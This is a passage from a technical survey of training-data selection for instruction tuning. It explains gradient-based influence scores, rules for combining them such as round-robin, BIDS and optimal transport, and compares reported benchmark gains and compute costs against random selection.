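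*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) tested the linear approximation on Qwen3-4B by moving one layer's parameters a set distance along a gradient and comparing the predicted and actual changes in the model's output. The predictions were accurate for distances up to 0.01 but broke down at 0.1. In experiments by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning moved the LoRA matrices of Llama-2-7B models between 0.11 and 0.13 from their starting values. The comparison is rough because the models and the parameters measured differ, but a complete fine-tuning run may well move the parameters beyond the range where gradients computed at the start give accurate predictions.

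## Combining scores into a training set

A score estimates the effect of one training example, but fine-tuning uses thousands of examples together. Keeping the highest-scoring 5% gives the best set only if the examples' effects are additive and one number can express an example's value for the whole validation set. In practice, similar examples have overlapping effects, and an example that helps with one validation question may do nothing for another.

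### Why duplicates add less than their scores

Suppose one SGD step uses two examples, $a$ and $b$, and subtracts $\eta(g_a + g_b)$ from the parameters. (A real batch averages the gradients, which has the same effect as lowering the learning rate.) If the validation loss has constant curvature $H$, it falls by

$$\eta \, g' \cdot (g_a + g_b) - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 (g_a + g_b)^{\top} H (g_a + g_b) = \Delta_a + \Delta_b - \eta^2 \, g_a^{\top} H g_b$$

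Here $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$ are the falls in loss that each example would produce alone, including its own curvature correction. The last term is the interaction between the two examples, which reduces the joint benefit when both gradients push the parameters the same way along a direction of high curvature.

In the two-parameter model, candidate A has gradient (4, 0), the curvatures are 10 and 1, and the learning rate is 0.01. One copy of A lowers the validation loss by 0.032. The interaction between two copies is 0.0001 × 4 × 10 × 4 = 0.016, so together they lower the loss by 0.032 + 0.032 − 0.016 = 0.048. Their first-order scores add up to a predicted decrease of 0.08.

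| Examples in the step | Sum of first-order scores | True fall in loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.04 | 0.032 |
| A, A | 0.08 | 0.048 |
| A, A, A | 0.12 | 0.048 |
| A, A, A, A | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| A, A, B | 0.09 | 0.058 |

Adding a third copy of A does not lower the loss, and adding a fourth raises it. If the pool held three copies of A, ranking by score would put all three ahead of B, even though replacing the third copy with B would lower the loss further.

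Examples can also help each other. A candidate with gradient (−1, 2) has the same first-order score as B but, used alone, lowers the loss slightly less than B does. Its interaction with A is negative, however, because it moves back along the steep direction where A overshoots. Together with A, it lowers the loss by 0.045, compared with 0.042 for A and B.

Putting the two examples in different batches doesn't remove the overlap. After a step on $a$, the validation gradient is $g' - \eta H g_a$, so the estimate for $b$ falls by the same $\eta^2 g_a^{\top} H g_b$. If $b$ is a copy of $a$, its gradient usually also shrinks, because the model has already learned part of what $b$ contains.

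The LESS pool contains more than 36 billion pairs of candidates, so computing every interaction is impractical. A simpler correction is to penalize candidates that are similar to examples already chosen, as Fan and colleagues do within each pretraining batch. Removing exact copies beforehand is easier still, but it misses differently worded examples that have nearly the same gradient.

### Averaging, best match and round-robin

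A candidate has a different score for each validation example, so these scores must be combined. The derivation supports averaging them, because the validation loss is an average over examples and its predicted fall is therefore the average of the predicted falls. Averaging the validation gradients before scoring gives the same result with dot products, but not with cosines, where it gives more weight to validation examples with large gradients than averaging the scores does.

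In LESS, Xia and colleagues average validation gradients within each subject in MMLU, each language in TyDiQA and each task in BBH, then give each candidate its highest score on any of these subtasks. This rule favors specialized examples, since a candidate needs to help with only one subtask. Nayak and colleagues call the version that compares candidates with individual validation examples "doubly greedy".

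Round-robin selection cycles through the validation examples until it reaches the budget. For each one, it adds the remaining candidate with the highest score for that example. With nine TyDiQA questions and a budget of 13,534 candidates, it selects about 1,500 for each question.

The three rules can choose entirely different sets. Suppose a team has two validation questions, one in Finnish and one in Bengali, and can keep two of five candidates.

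| Candidate | Finnish score | Bengali score | Average | Best match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.450 | 0.90 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.400 | 0.80 |
| R | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.60 |
| S | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| T | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.55 |

Averaging selects S and T, which help with both questions. Best match selects P and Q, so the training set has no example for the Bengali question. Round-robin selects P for Finnish and R for Bengali.

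If these were accurate dot-product scores and the examples' effects added up, S and T would be the right choice, because they have the highest total. The argument for the other rules is that these conditions don't fully hold in practice. For instance, P and Q may teach much the same thing, or scores for one question may be higher than scores for another for reasons unrelated to usefulness.

Differences in scale between validation examples do not affect round-robin, because it uses only the order of candidates within each column. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found this useful when selecting data for several tasks by embedding similarity. Scores for GSM8K were consistently higher than those for AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, so GSM8K dominated the average across tasks. Round-robin gave better results on average with both kinds of embedding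 tested.

This method has its own weaknesses. Every validation question gets the same number of picks, even if nothing in the pool helps with it or the model can already answer it. And because each pick doesn't take earlier ones into account, many of the examples picked for a question can be near-copies of each other.

### Nearest neighbors and optimal transport

Optimal transport measures how far apart two collections are by the least effort needed to turn one into the other. In data selection, each validation example starts with an equal share of mass, which moves to candidate training examples. The effort is the mass times the distance it travels. A candidate that receives a lot of mass is a good choice.

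Without any other condition, each validation example would send its whole share to the nearest candidate. *TSDS* (Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas, 2024) therefore adds a penalty for concentrating the mass. Liu et al. prove that, with one form of this penalty, the best plan divides each validation example's share equally among its $K$ nearest candidates. The strength of the penalty determines $K$.

With $K = 1$ in the small table, all of the Finnish question's mass goes to P and all of the Bengali question's mass goes to R, as in the first round of round-robin. With $K = 3$, the Finnish question's mass is divided among P, Q and S, and the Bengali question's among R, T and S, so S receives twice as much as any other candidate. A small $K$ therefore favors candidates that are very close to one validation example, while a larger $K$ favors those that are reasonably close to several.

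Duplicates can distort this plan too. If 100 of the $K$ neighbors are copies of one example, their shared content gets 100 times the mass of any other neighbor. Liu and colleagues divide each candidate's mass by an estimate of the density of candidates around it, so 100 exact copies together count as one example. They report that performance held steady when they duplicated 1% of the candidates up to 1,000 times, while the baseline methods lost two points of F1, a standard accuracy measure.

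This correction works best when a program samples training examples in proportion to their mass, as in *TSDS*. Nayak and colleagues instead keep the candidates with the most mass. Because each of the 100 copies has only a hundredth of the usual mass, this method may leave out their content altogether.

Using gradients from a LESS-style warmup run, *TSDS* averaged 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than LESS across MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH with Llama-2-7B, and 0.5 to 2.8 points higher with Mistral-7B. The selection rule may not account for all of this gain, because *TSDS* also draws a new sample every epoch. Over four epochs, the model can train on up to four times as many different examples as it would with a fixed selection.

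Nayak and colleagues also propose unbalanced optimal transport, which replaces strict requirements on the amount of mass with penalties. Their settings relax the requirement only for candidates, so the method can ignore irrelevant candidates, but an unusual validation example must still send out its full share of mass.

They interpret all these rules as ways of making the selected set resemble the validation set, and prove that a smaller distance between the two tightens an upper bound on the test loss. The proof assumes a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, which the usual language-model loss does not. The bound also depends on the training error and on how well any single model could fit all the data, so a set close to the validation set can still produce a bad model. A later section covers their controlled comparison of the rules.

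### BIDS

A best-match rule compares scores across validation examples, and those scores may not be comparable. If every candidate's score for one validation example rose by the same amount, the ranking for that example would stay the same, but more candidates would have it as their best match. Dai and colleagues found that such differences in score level affected what LESS selected for a model meant to do well on several tasks.

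They scored about 288,000 examples from UltraInteract, a collection of math, coding and logic problems, against 50 validation examples from each of seven benchmarks. Because the average score for MMLU was high, MMLU was the best match for more of the selected examples than any other benchmark, even though BBH is closer to UltraInteract's content. The high scores for MMLU brought no real gain in accuracy.

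Their method, BIDS (Balanced and Influential Data Selection), puts the scores on a common scale before choosing. If $A_{ij}$ is the score of candidate $i$ for validation example $j$, the normalized score is

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of column $j$. BIDS then builds the set one example at a time. At each step, it adds the candidate with the largest value of

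$$\max_j \left( \tilde A_{ij} - \text{average of } \tilde A_{kj} \text{ over the examples } k \text{ already chosen} \right)$$

In the small table, BIDS picks P first, with normalized scores of 1.07 for Finnish and −1.09 for Bengali. Q scores no higher than P on either question, so its value is now 0. R has a normalized Bengali score of 0.89, which is 1.98 above the current average, and BIDS picks it next.

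BIDS picks the candidate whose score exceeds the set's average by the largest margin on any validation example. Dai and colleagues describe this as choosing for the least-served task, but it is slightly different, because a candidate with an extreme score on a well-served task can still be picked. The rule also doesn't remove duplicates. A second copy of P has no value immediately after the first, but once the set holds thousands of examples, one more copy barely changes the average, and BIDS can keep adding copies.

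The next table gives the average over the seven benchmarks at each selection budget.

| Selection | Llama-3-8B, 5% | 10% | 15% | Mistral-7B, 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| Best-matching task (LESS) | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 41.8 |
| Best-matching validation example | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 42.0 |
| Sum of scores | 44.2 | 44.6 | 44.9 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
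| Best-matching example, normalized | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 41.0 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 |

BIDS was the best or joint best in every column. Normalization and step-by-step selection each added about half a point on average. The gains are small but fairly consistent across models and budgets, though the averages have no standard deviations.

Much of the improvement comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. With Llama-3-8B and a 10% budget, BIDS beat random selection by 5.6 points on IFEval, about two thirds of its total gain over the seven benchmarks. Four epochs on the 15% of the pool selected by BIDS also beat one epoch on the full pool overall, by 47.1 to 46.9, and this lead came from IFEval too. The full pool gave better results on five of the seven benchmarks, but BIDS led by 5.9 points on IFEval. BIDS didn't save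 computation in this comparison, because the warmup run that produced the influence scores covered the entire pool for four epochs.

On the original LESS pool, with a 10% budget and five benchmarks, BIDS averaged 44.4, the LESS rule 37.8 and random selection 38.4. Most of BIDS's lead over LESS comes from BBH, where models trained on the LESS selection often stopped as soon as they had written "Let's think step by step". Their accuracy on BBH fell to 24.3%, compared with 53.5% for BIDS. Without BBH, the lead is about one point.

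When Dai and colleagues added normalization and then step-by-step selection, the chosen examples' average scores fell for most tasks, while benchmark results improved. They take this as evidence that the effects of high-scoring examples aren't additive. Inaccurate scores could produce the same pattern.

The method also works with scores that don't come from gradients. With scores based on hidden-state similarity, it raised the Llama-3-8B average at a 5% budget from 41.8 to 44.8, slightly above the result with gradient scores. Selection takes less than a minute on one GPU once the scores exist, so the method is worth trying for a team that already has scores for several tasks.

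### Influence Distillation

BIDS corrects for imbalance without estimating interactions. Nikdan and colleagues start from the interactions themselves. Their method, Influence Distillation, gives each of $n$ candidates a weight $w_i$ and predicts the validation loss after one step on the weighted pool. Apart from constants, the quantity to minimize is

$$-p^{\top} w + \frac{\eta}{2}\, w^{\top} Q\, w, \qquad p_i = g' \cdot g_i, \qquad Q_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\, g_i^{\top} H g_j$$

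The vector $p$ holds the usual dot-product scores. The diagonal of $Q$ holds each example's own curvature correction, and the other entries hold the interactions between pairs of examples.

Minimizing this directly gives $w = Q^{-1}p/\eta$, and these weights can be extreme. Without the division by $n$, the best weights are 2.5 for A and 100 for B, although A's first-order score is four times B's. That solution moves the model to the predicted minimum in one step, so it relies on the gradients staying accurate over the whole distance. With other candidates, some weights can be negative. In a small regression test, weights of this kind stopped being useful after one step.

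Nikdan and colleagues therefore require the weights to be nonnegative and sum to $n$, and they penalize uneven weights with the term $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$. For Adam, they hold the stored averages fixed, as in frozen-state scoring.

**Omitting $Q$.** Most of the experiments omit $Q$. The justification is a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, in which the second-order term was negligible for a step on 128 random examples at learning rates up to $10^{-4}$. This test provides little evidence about a whole run. If a model trains on $N$ examples with the same gradient, the first-order term grows with $N$ and the second-order term with $N^2$. For copies of A, the second-order term is 20% of the first-order term with one copy and 60% with three. The test also appears to use the formula for plain gradient descent, and an Adam step at the same learning rate is usually much longer.

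Without $Q$, the solution is

$$w_i = \max\left(0, \frac{p_i + \tau}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\tau$ makes the weights add up to $n$. Only the highest-scoring candidates get a positive weight, and Nikdan and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ until their number matches the budget. Two copies of the same example get the same weight, so the interactions that motivated the method no longer affect the selection.

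The final training doesn't use the weights either. With Llama-2-7B, scaling each example's loss by its weight gave an average gain of 1.5 points over random selection, compared with 1.9 without the scaling. The method also normalizes gradients and selects training examples for each validation example in turn, so in practice it is round-robin selection by cosine score, with an efficient way to approximate the gradients.

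That approximation computes full gradients for only 4,096 randomly chosen candidates, called landmarks. For every candidate, it computes a short vector that measures how the output of the model's first four layers responds to small random changes in those layers' parameters. It expresses each candidate's vector as a weighted sum of the landmarks' vectors, then estimates the candidate's score by applying the same weights to the landmarks' scores. If a candidate's vector is 0.7 times one landmark's plus 0.3 times another's, its score is 0.7 times the first landmark's score plus 0.3 times the second's.

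The researchers estimate that selection takes about a third of the computation of one forward pass over the pool, excluding a short warmup run. The four scoring passes in LESS take roughly 25 times as much.

Nikdan and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and tested the models on six benchmarks, with three seeds. The table shows the average gain over random selection, in points. RDS+ selects examples by the similarity between averaged hidden states.

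| Model | RDS+ | Influence Distillation | Full dataset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.85 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.65 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.28 | 6.52 | 7.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.28 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B comes almost entirely from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, where accuracy rose from 16.5 to 54.4 with a standard deviation of 13 points. On the other five benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, neither selection nor the full dataset made much difference. The Llama-2-7B results support the method most clearly, with higher scores than random selection on all six benchmarks.

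The researchers did not run LESS. Their closest comparison replaced the short vectors with true gradients, which they expect to perform much like LESS. In a single run with Llama-2-7B, true gradients scored 43.7 on BBH and 84.5 on SQuAD, compared with 43.2 and 83.2 for the standard version. The approximation therefore seems to lose little accuracy. But both versions used round-robin, so the comparison can't show whether Influence Distillation selects better data than LESS with its best-match rule.

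## Gains reported from training on high-scoring examples

To test LESS, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned models on the top-scoring 5% of their pool, on a random 5%, and on the whole pool. They selected a separate 5% for each target task. The numbers after ± are standard deviations over three trials.

| Model | Target | Untuned | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Whole pool |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 ± 0.5 | 50.2 ± 0.5 | 51.6 |
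| | TyDiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 ± 0.4 | 56.2 ± 0.7 | 54.0 |
| | BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 ± 0.5 | 41.5 ± 0.6 | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 ± 0.1 | 54.0 ± 0.7 | 54.5 |
| | TyDiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 ± 1.3 | 54.6 ± 0.3 | 54.3 |
| | BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 ± 1.6 | 50.6 ± 0.6 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 ± 0.1 | 61.8 ± 0.4 | 60.4 |
| | TyDiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 ± 0.2 | 60.3 ± 2.4 | 57.7 |
| | BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 ± 0.1 | 56.0 ± 1.0 | 53.0 |

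LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points. The gains range from 0.6 to 3.7 points, and four of the nine are below 2, although Xia and colleagues describe them as 2 to 5 points. The gains for Llama-2-7B are far larger than the standard deviations, but the 0.6-point gain for Llama-2-13B on MMLU could easily be noise.

The comparison with the whole pool is closer. LESS did better in five of the nine cases, but for the two Llama models its average was within 0.3 points of the whole pool's. It did clearly better with Mistral-7B, averaging 59.4 to the whole pool's 57.0. A random 5% averaged 57.1 on the same model, so adding the other 95% of the pool did not raise the average. Xia and colleagues suspect that the pool contains examples that can be irrelevant or harmful for a given task. The whole-pool results have no standard deviations, so differences of a few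 tenths of a point mean little.

Every kind of fine-tuning in the table lowered the MMLU scores of Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, though the drop was smaller with LESS than with random selection. Xia and colleagues suggest that the pool may not contain enough examples that would help these stronger models. Averaged over the three targets, LESS still improved on the untuned models, by 5.9 points for Llama-2-7B, 1.5 for Llama-2-13B and 3.7 for Mistral-7B.

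The researchers chose each final checkpoint using the same validation examples that had guided data selection. This probably didn't inflate the gains, because they didn't use the test answers and treated the other models the same way. It could even have put LESS at a disadvantage, because a model trained on data chosen to suit those examples may do well on them without doing equally well on the test. Noise is a bigger problem. For TyDiQA, the researchers used nine questions to choose which of four checkpoints to test, so one lucky answer could change the result.

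Xia and colleagues also tried two other targets, each with ten validation examples. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, training on the LESS selection scored 48.0 and training on the whole pool scored 44.0. On GSM8K, the whole pool did better, scoring 30.5 to 21.0 for LESS. LESS beat random selection on both, by at least 7 points on TruthfulQA and 4 on GSM8K. They attribute the GSM8K result to the CoT part of the pool, which contains many similar math problems. If so, a 5% budget leaves out a lot of useful data, however good the ranking is.

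### Simpler ways to choose the data

Xia and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to compare LESS with three methods that need no gradients. BM25 matches words. DSIR compares the frequencies of short word sequences in the candidates and the validation set. RDS (representation-based data selection) compares the model's final-layer hidden state at the last token of each example.

| Selection by | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH | Average |
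|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| BM25 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 | 46.7 |
| DSIR | 46.1 | 44.5 | 36.8 | 42.5 |
| RDS | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 | 42.8 |
| LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 49.3 |

BM25 helped slightly, while DSIR and RDS did worse than random selection. DSIR had too few validation examples to estimate its frequencies reliably, and it tended to pick short texts. Xia and colleagues conclude that LESS is the only consistently effective method of the four. These results support that, but later work got much better results by selecting examples with hidden states, as RDS does.

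Xia and colleagues also tried training directly on the validation examples for 100 steps, instead of selecting data from the pool. LESS did better in eight of nine comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on TyDiQA, though, training on nine questions gave a score of 52.8, as good as training on 13,500 random examples. This baseline may be weaker than it needs to be, because the researchers picked its best checkpoint by performance on the same examples it was training on, which favors a model that has memorized them.

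### RDS+ and larger pools

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested nine methods on much larger pools. They used all the data from which two public instruction datasets, Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, were sampled, which gave pools of 5.8 million and 4.8 million examples.

Their own method, RDS+, also compares hidden states, but it averages them over the whole example instead of using only the last token. In an example with $L$ tokens, token $i$ gets the weight

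$$w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

For four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get larger weights because each token's hidden state reflects only the text up to that point. RDS+ then selects candidates round-robin by cosine similarity to the validation examples.

The researchers selected 10,000 examples for each task from a 200,000-example sample of the first pool, then trained all the parameters of Llama-2-7B for two epochs. They used round-robin selection for LESS too.

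| Target | Random choice | Random, balanced by source | LESS | RDS+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 45.8 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | 17.2 | 16.6 | 21.5 | 20.9 |
| BBH | 41.5 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| TyDiQA | 52.7 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Code | 27.0 | 27.9 | 19.6 | 31.8 |
| SQuAD | 83.5 | 80.6 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 18.4 | 33.2 | 37.9 | 42.3 |
| Average | 40.9 | 42.2 | 44.2 | 46.4 |

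Both methods beat random selection on average, and RDS+ beat LESS by 2.2 points. Most of that lead comes from code, where RDS+ was ahead by 12.2 points, or about 18 of the 148 test problems. Without code, the lead shrinks to about half a point. On the three targets from the original LESS study, LESS was ahead by 1.3 points because of its result on TyDiQA. Only the random baselines were run more than once, so the table is stronger evidence that hidden states can compete with gradients than that they are better.

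Hidden states did much better here than in the LESS study, and the new averaging doesn't explain why. When Ivison and colleagues used only the last token, the average score fell by one point, to 45.4, which is still above LESS. In the LESS study, a last-token method scored 3.2 points below random selection. The two studies also differ in selection rules, pools and training methods. Round-robin selection may have made much of the difference, since the LESS study gave each candidate its best score on any subtask.

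The average for RDS+ rose from 46.4 to 50.5 when it selected from the full 5.8 million examples, while both random baselines stayed near 41. Ivison and colleagues did not run LESS on this pool because computing gradients for it at three checkpoints would have exceeded their budget, so their results don't show whether LESS would also benefit from a larger pool.

They also used RDS+ to build a single training set for all seven tasks. With 326,000 examples, the model averaged 50.9, compared with 50.8 for the whole pool and 49.5 for Tülu 2, a hand-built mixture of the same size. Random selection scored 47.5 when balanced by source and 44.5 when not. The two random baselines therefore differed by three points, which is as large as many of the gains reported for selection methods.

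RDS+ also did best with a newer model. When Ivison and colleagues used it to select 939,000 examples from the second pool for Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting model averaged 76.1. The two random baselines scored 74.6 and 74.7, and the official Tülu 3 fine-tuned model scored 73.3.

### Results on newer models

*LESSER* compares the methods on four models, including Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B, with three training seeds each. Nayak and colleagues produced most of the baseline results. The method that gives the study its name replaces the full gradient with the gradient of the model's output layer:

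$$\sum_t (p_t - e_t)\, h_t^{\top}$$

Here $p_t$ holds the predicted probabilities for token $t$, $e_t$ has a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere, and $h_t$ is the final hidden state. All three are available after a forward pass, so scoring needs no backward pass. This reduces the arithmetic of scoring by a factor of 9.7 compared with LESS.

The next table gives averages over TyDiQA, GSM8K, BBH, code and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each method selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 197,196.

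| Model | Random | RDS+ | LESS | LESSER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.4 | 33.6 | 33.4 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.4 | 63.9 | 64.4 | 64.7 |

LESS beat random selection by about one point on every model. The gain depended heavily on the task. It was 1.5 to 3.6 points on TyDiQA and 1.0 to 5.3 on GSM8K, but at most 0.6 on MMLU-Pro. On code, LESS scored about four points below random selection for Llama-2-7B and OLMo3-7B. Ivison and colleagues also found a large loss on code, so this may be a real weakness of the method.

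Gains over random selection were often larger when fewer examples were selected. For Llama-3.2-3B on TyDiQA, LESS scored 12.7 points higher than random selection with 1,000 examples and 3.6 points higher with 10,000. A large random set is more likely to contain some useful examples, so selection adds less.

LESS and LESSER reached similar scores with very different data. When each selected 5,000 examples, the two sets had between 143 and 1,004 in common, depending on the model and task. Many different sets seem to work about equally well, so a gain over random selection is weak evidence that a method has found the best examples in the pool.

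Some of the gains may also come from avoiding examples that make the model worse. After training on random data, OLMo3-7B scored 61.5 on GSM8K with 1,000 examples, 28.7 with 5,000 and 70.0 with 10,000, and these scores varied widely between seeds. With any of the three selection methods, it scored between 73.0 and 76.4. The comparison omits the model's score before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether training on the selected data improved its mathematical ability or only preserved it. The comparison also omits training on the whole pool.

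Other recent studies suggest that training on the whole pool can be an easy baseline to beat. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 38.8 on four reasoning tasks after training on the whole pool and 39.4 after training on random examples from it. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) reports that training on half the data worked about as well as training on all of it for every dataset and model tested. Random selection was often the best method in that study, although the other methods scored examples by difficulty instead of by their influence on a target task.

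### Gains at equal compute

Compute used for scoring can instead be used to train on more data. The formulas that Ivison and colleagues use allow a comparison of the two options. The table shows the compute for selecting 10,000 examples from 200,000 and training for two epochs, where one unit is a forward and backward pass on one example.

| Method | Selection | Training | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
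| Random choice | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| RDS+ | 133,000 | 20,000 | 153,000 |
| LESS, three checkpoints | 600,000 | 20,000 | 620,000 |
| Whole pool | 0 | 400,000 | 400,000 |

(The formula for RDS+ appears to include two forward passes over the pool, although the method needs only one, so its true total may be lower.)

LESS uses 31 times as much compute as random selection and about 1.5 times as much as training on the whole pool. *LESSER*, which accounts for compute in more detail, reports that computing gradients takes 97% of the combined compute for scoring and training when LESS selects 10,000 examples, and 99.7% when it selects 1,000.

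For one model and one task, LESS should therefore be compared with training on the whole pool rather than on a small random sample. In the original experiments, LESS took slightly more passes than full training and averaged 0.6 points higher across all nine comparisons, with the entire lead coming from Mistral-7B. Reusing the stored gradients for several models or scoring with a smaller model makes the comparison more favorable to LESS.

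Yin and Rush, in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, estimate that gradient-based selection makes the best use of a compute budget only when the trained model is about ten times the size of the scoring model. For selection by perplexity, the ratio is about five. Many of the more powerful methods they tested were almost never the best use of compute. Ivison and colleagues point out that this analysis assumes a single epoch of training, which is unusual for instruction tuning. Training for more epochs would take more compute, which would make selection look better by comparison.

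On the pool of 5.8 million examples, Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ used compute better than random selection when selecting roughly 326,000 examples or more. At roughly 326,000, it matched the average score from training on the whole pool with about 39% of the compute. With LESS, scoring alone would have taken more compute than training on the whole pool.

### Selection without a target task

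Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion, stated in the subtitle of *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale: Random Selection is Almost All You Need*. (The first author is Tingyu Xia, not Mengzhou Xia, who led the work on LESS.) They tested LESS and five other methods on OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million mostly model-written examples, and on 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT.

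Most of the methods score examples without using a target task. LESS needs a validation set, so the researchers gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool. They then trained models on the 10,000 examples each method selected and averaged the models' scores on reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following.

| Model and pool | Untuned | LESS | Random, five draws | Whole pool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
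| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 52.9 | 55.5 | 57.0 to 59.3 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, OpenHermes | 43.2 | 50.8 | 51.6 to 54.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 52.9 | 53.8 | 58.5 to 59.6 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, WildChat | 43.2 | 53.5 | 52.8 to 54.4 | 54.6 |

In three of the four settings, LESS did worse than the worst of five random draws. This is little evidence about selecting data for a particular task, because the validation set was a random sample of the pool, which made the pool itself the target. A random selection already represents the pool well, whereas keeping only the highest-scoring examples can lose variety. Drawing high-scoring examples from each of many clusters raised LESS's OpenHermes averages by 0.9 points for Qwen2-7B and 0.5 for Llama-3-8B, which fits this explanation, but both averages stayed below every random draw.

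The study shows that gradient scores are a poor way to choose data for a general-purpose model when nobody has specified what the model should be good at. Xia, Yu and colleagues make the related point that the usefulness of LESS depends strongly on the quality of its validation set.

The researchers' significance tests are weak evidence for their conclusion that the methods are no better than random selection. None of the methods was significantly better, but the tests appear to pool scores from different benchmarks, which range from about 30 to over 80, and differences that large would hide a gain of two or three points. The five random draws are more informative. On OpenHermes, the best and worst draws differed by more than two points on both models, so a study that compares its method with a single random sample could report a gain of that size by luck.

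### Effects on other abilities

The LESS experiments tested each model only on the task the researchers had selected its data for. A higher score on that task could come with losses elsewhere. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting such losses by adding a second set of prompts on which the model's behavior should stay the same.

They measure the unwanted change, or drift, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities on these prompts before and after the update. For a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$, this is approximately

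$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F \, \Delta\theta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information, describes how strongly the outputs respond to movement in each direction. The aim is to lower the target loss as much as possible without exceeding a limit on drift or on the length of the step. When both limits matter, the best direction is

$$\Delta\theta \propto -(F + \alpha I)^{-1} g'$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the limits. If the team allows unlimited drift, the direction becomes $-g'$, the one that a plain gradient score favors.

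In the two-parameter model, the validation gradient is (1, 1). Suppose $F = \text{diag}(9, 0)$ and $\alpha = 1$, so only the first parameter affects the behavior the team wants to keep. The gradient to match is then (0.1, 1). Candidate A, with gradient (4, 0), has a dot product of 0.4 with it, and candidate B, with gradient (0, 1), has a dot product of 1. A ranked first on the plain score, but its gain would come from moving the parameter the team wants to protect.

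Jung and colleagues build the set one example at a time so that its combined gradient comes close to the best direction, rather than simply ranking candidates by this dot product. In tests on code, medical questions, emotional support conversations and instruction following, they report target scores competitive with other selection methods and less damage to the behaviors they had chosen to protect. The method can only protect behaviors that the reference prompts cover, so a team has to know in advance which behaviors it wants to preserve.

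## Whether the order of scores predicts loss and task performance

Studies of data selection usually compare whole methods, so when one method performs better, the reason could be the vectors it compares, its selection rule, or the pool it draws from. Three studies from earlier sections differed in nearly all of these.

| Method | What it compares | Similarity measure | Selection rule | Pool | Budget |
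|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | Gradients | Cosine | Best match | Part of Tülu 1 | 5% |
| TSDS | Gradients | Straight-line distance | Nearest neighbors | Part of Tülu 1 | 0.5%, 1% and 5% |
| RDS+ | Hidden states | Cosine | Round-robin | Tülu 2 | 10,000 examples |

Nayak and colleagues varied the vectors and the selection rule separately. The vectors were LESS gradients, RDS+ hidden states, and embeddings from GTR-T5, a small ready-made model that turns a text into a single vector. For all three, they used cosine similarity and selected from the same sample of about 198,000 Tülu 2 examples. They trained Llama-2-7B in most of the experiments.

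| Target | Validation examples | Test questions | Worked examples in the test prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BBH | 81 | 6,511 | 3 |
| Code | 16 | 148 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 1,319 | 8 |
| TyDiQA | 9 | 5,077 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 70 | 12,032 | 0 |

### The quantile test

If scores put examples in the right order, models trained on higher-ranked examples should do better than models trained on lower-ranked ones. To check this, Nayak and colleagues ran round-robin selection until it had ranked every candidate. They divided the ranking into ten bands of nearly 20,000 examples each, took the first 500 from each band, and trained a separate model on each set. They then computed the rank correlation between a band's position and its model's result.

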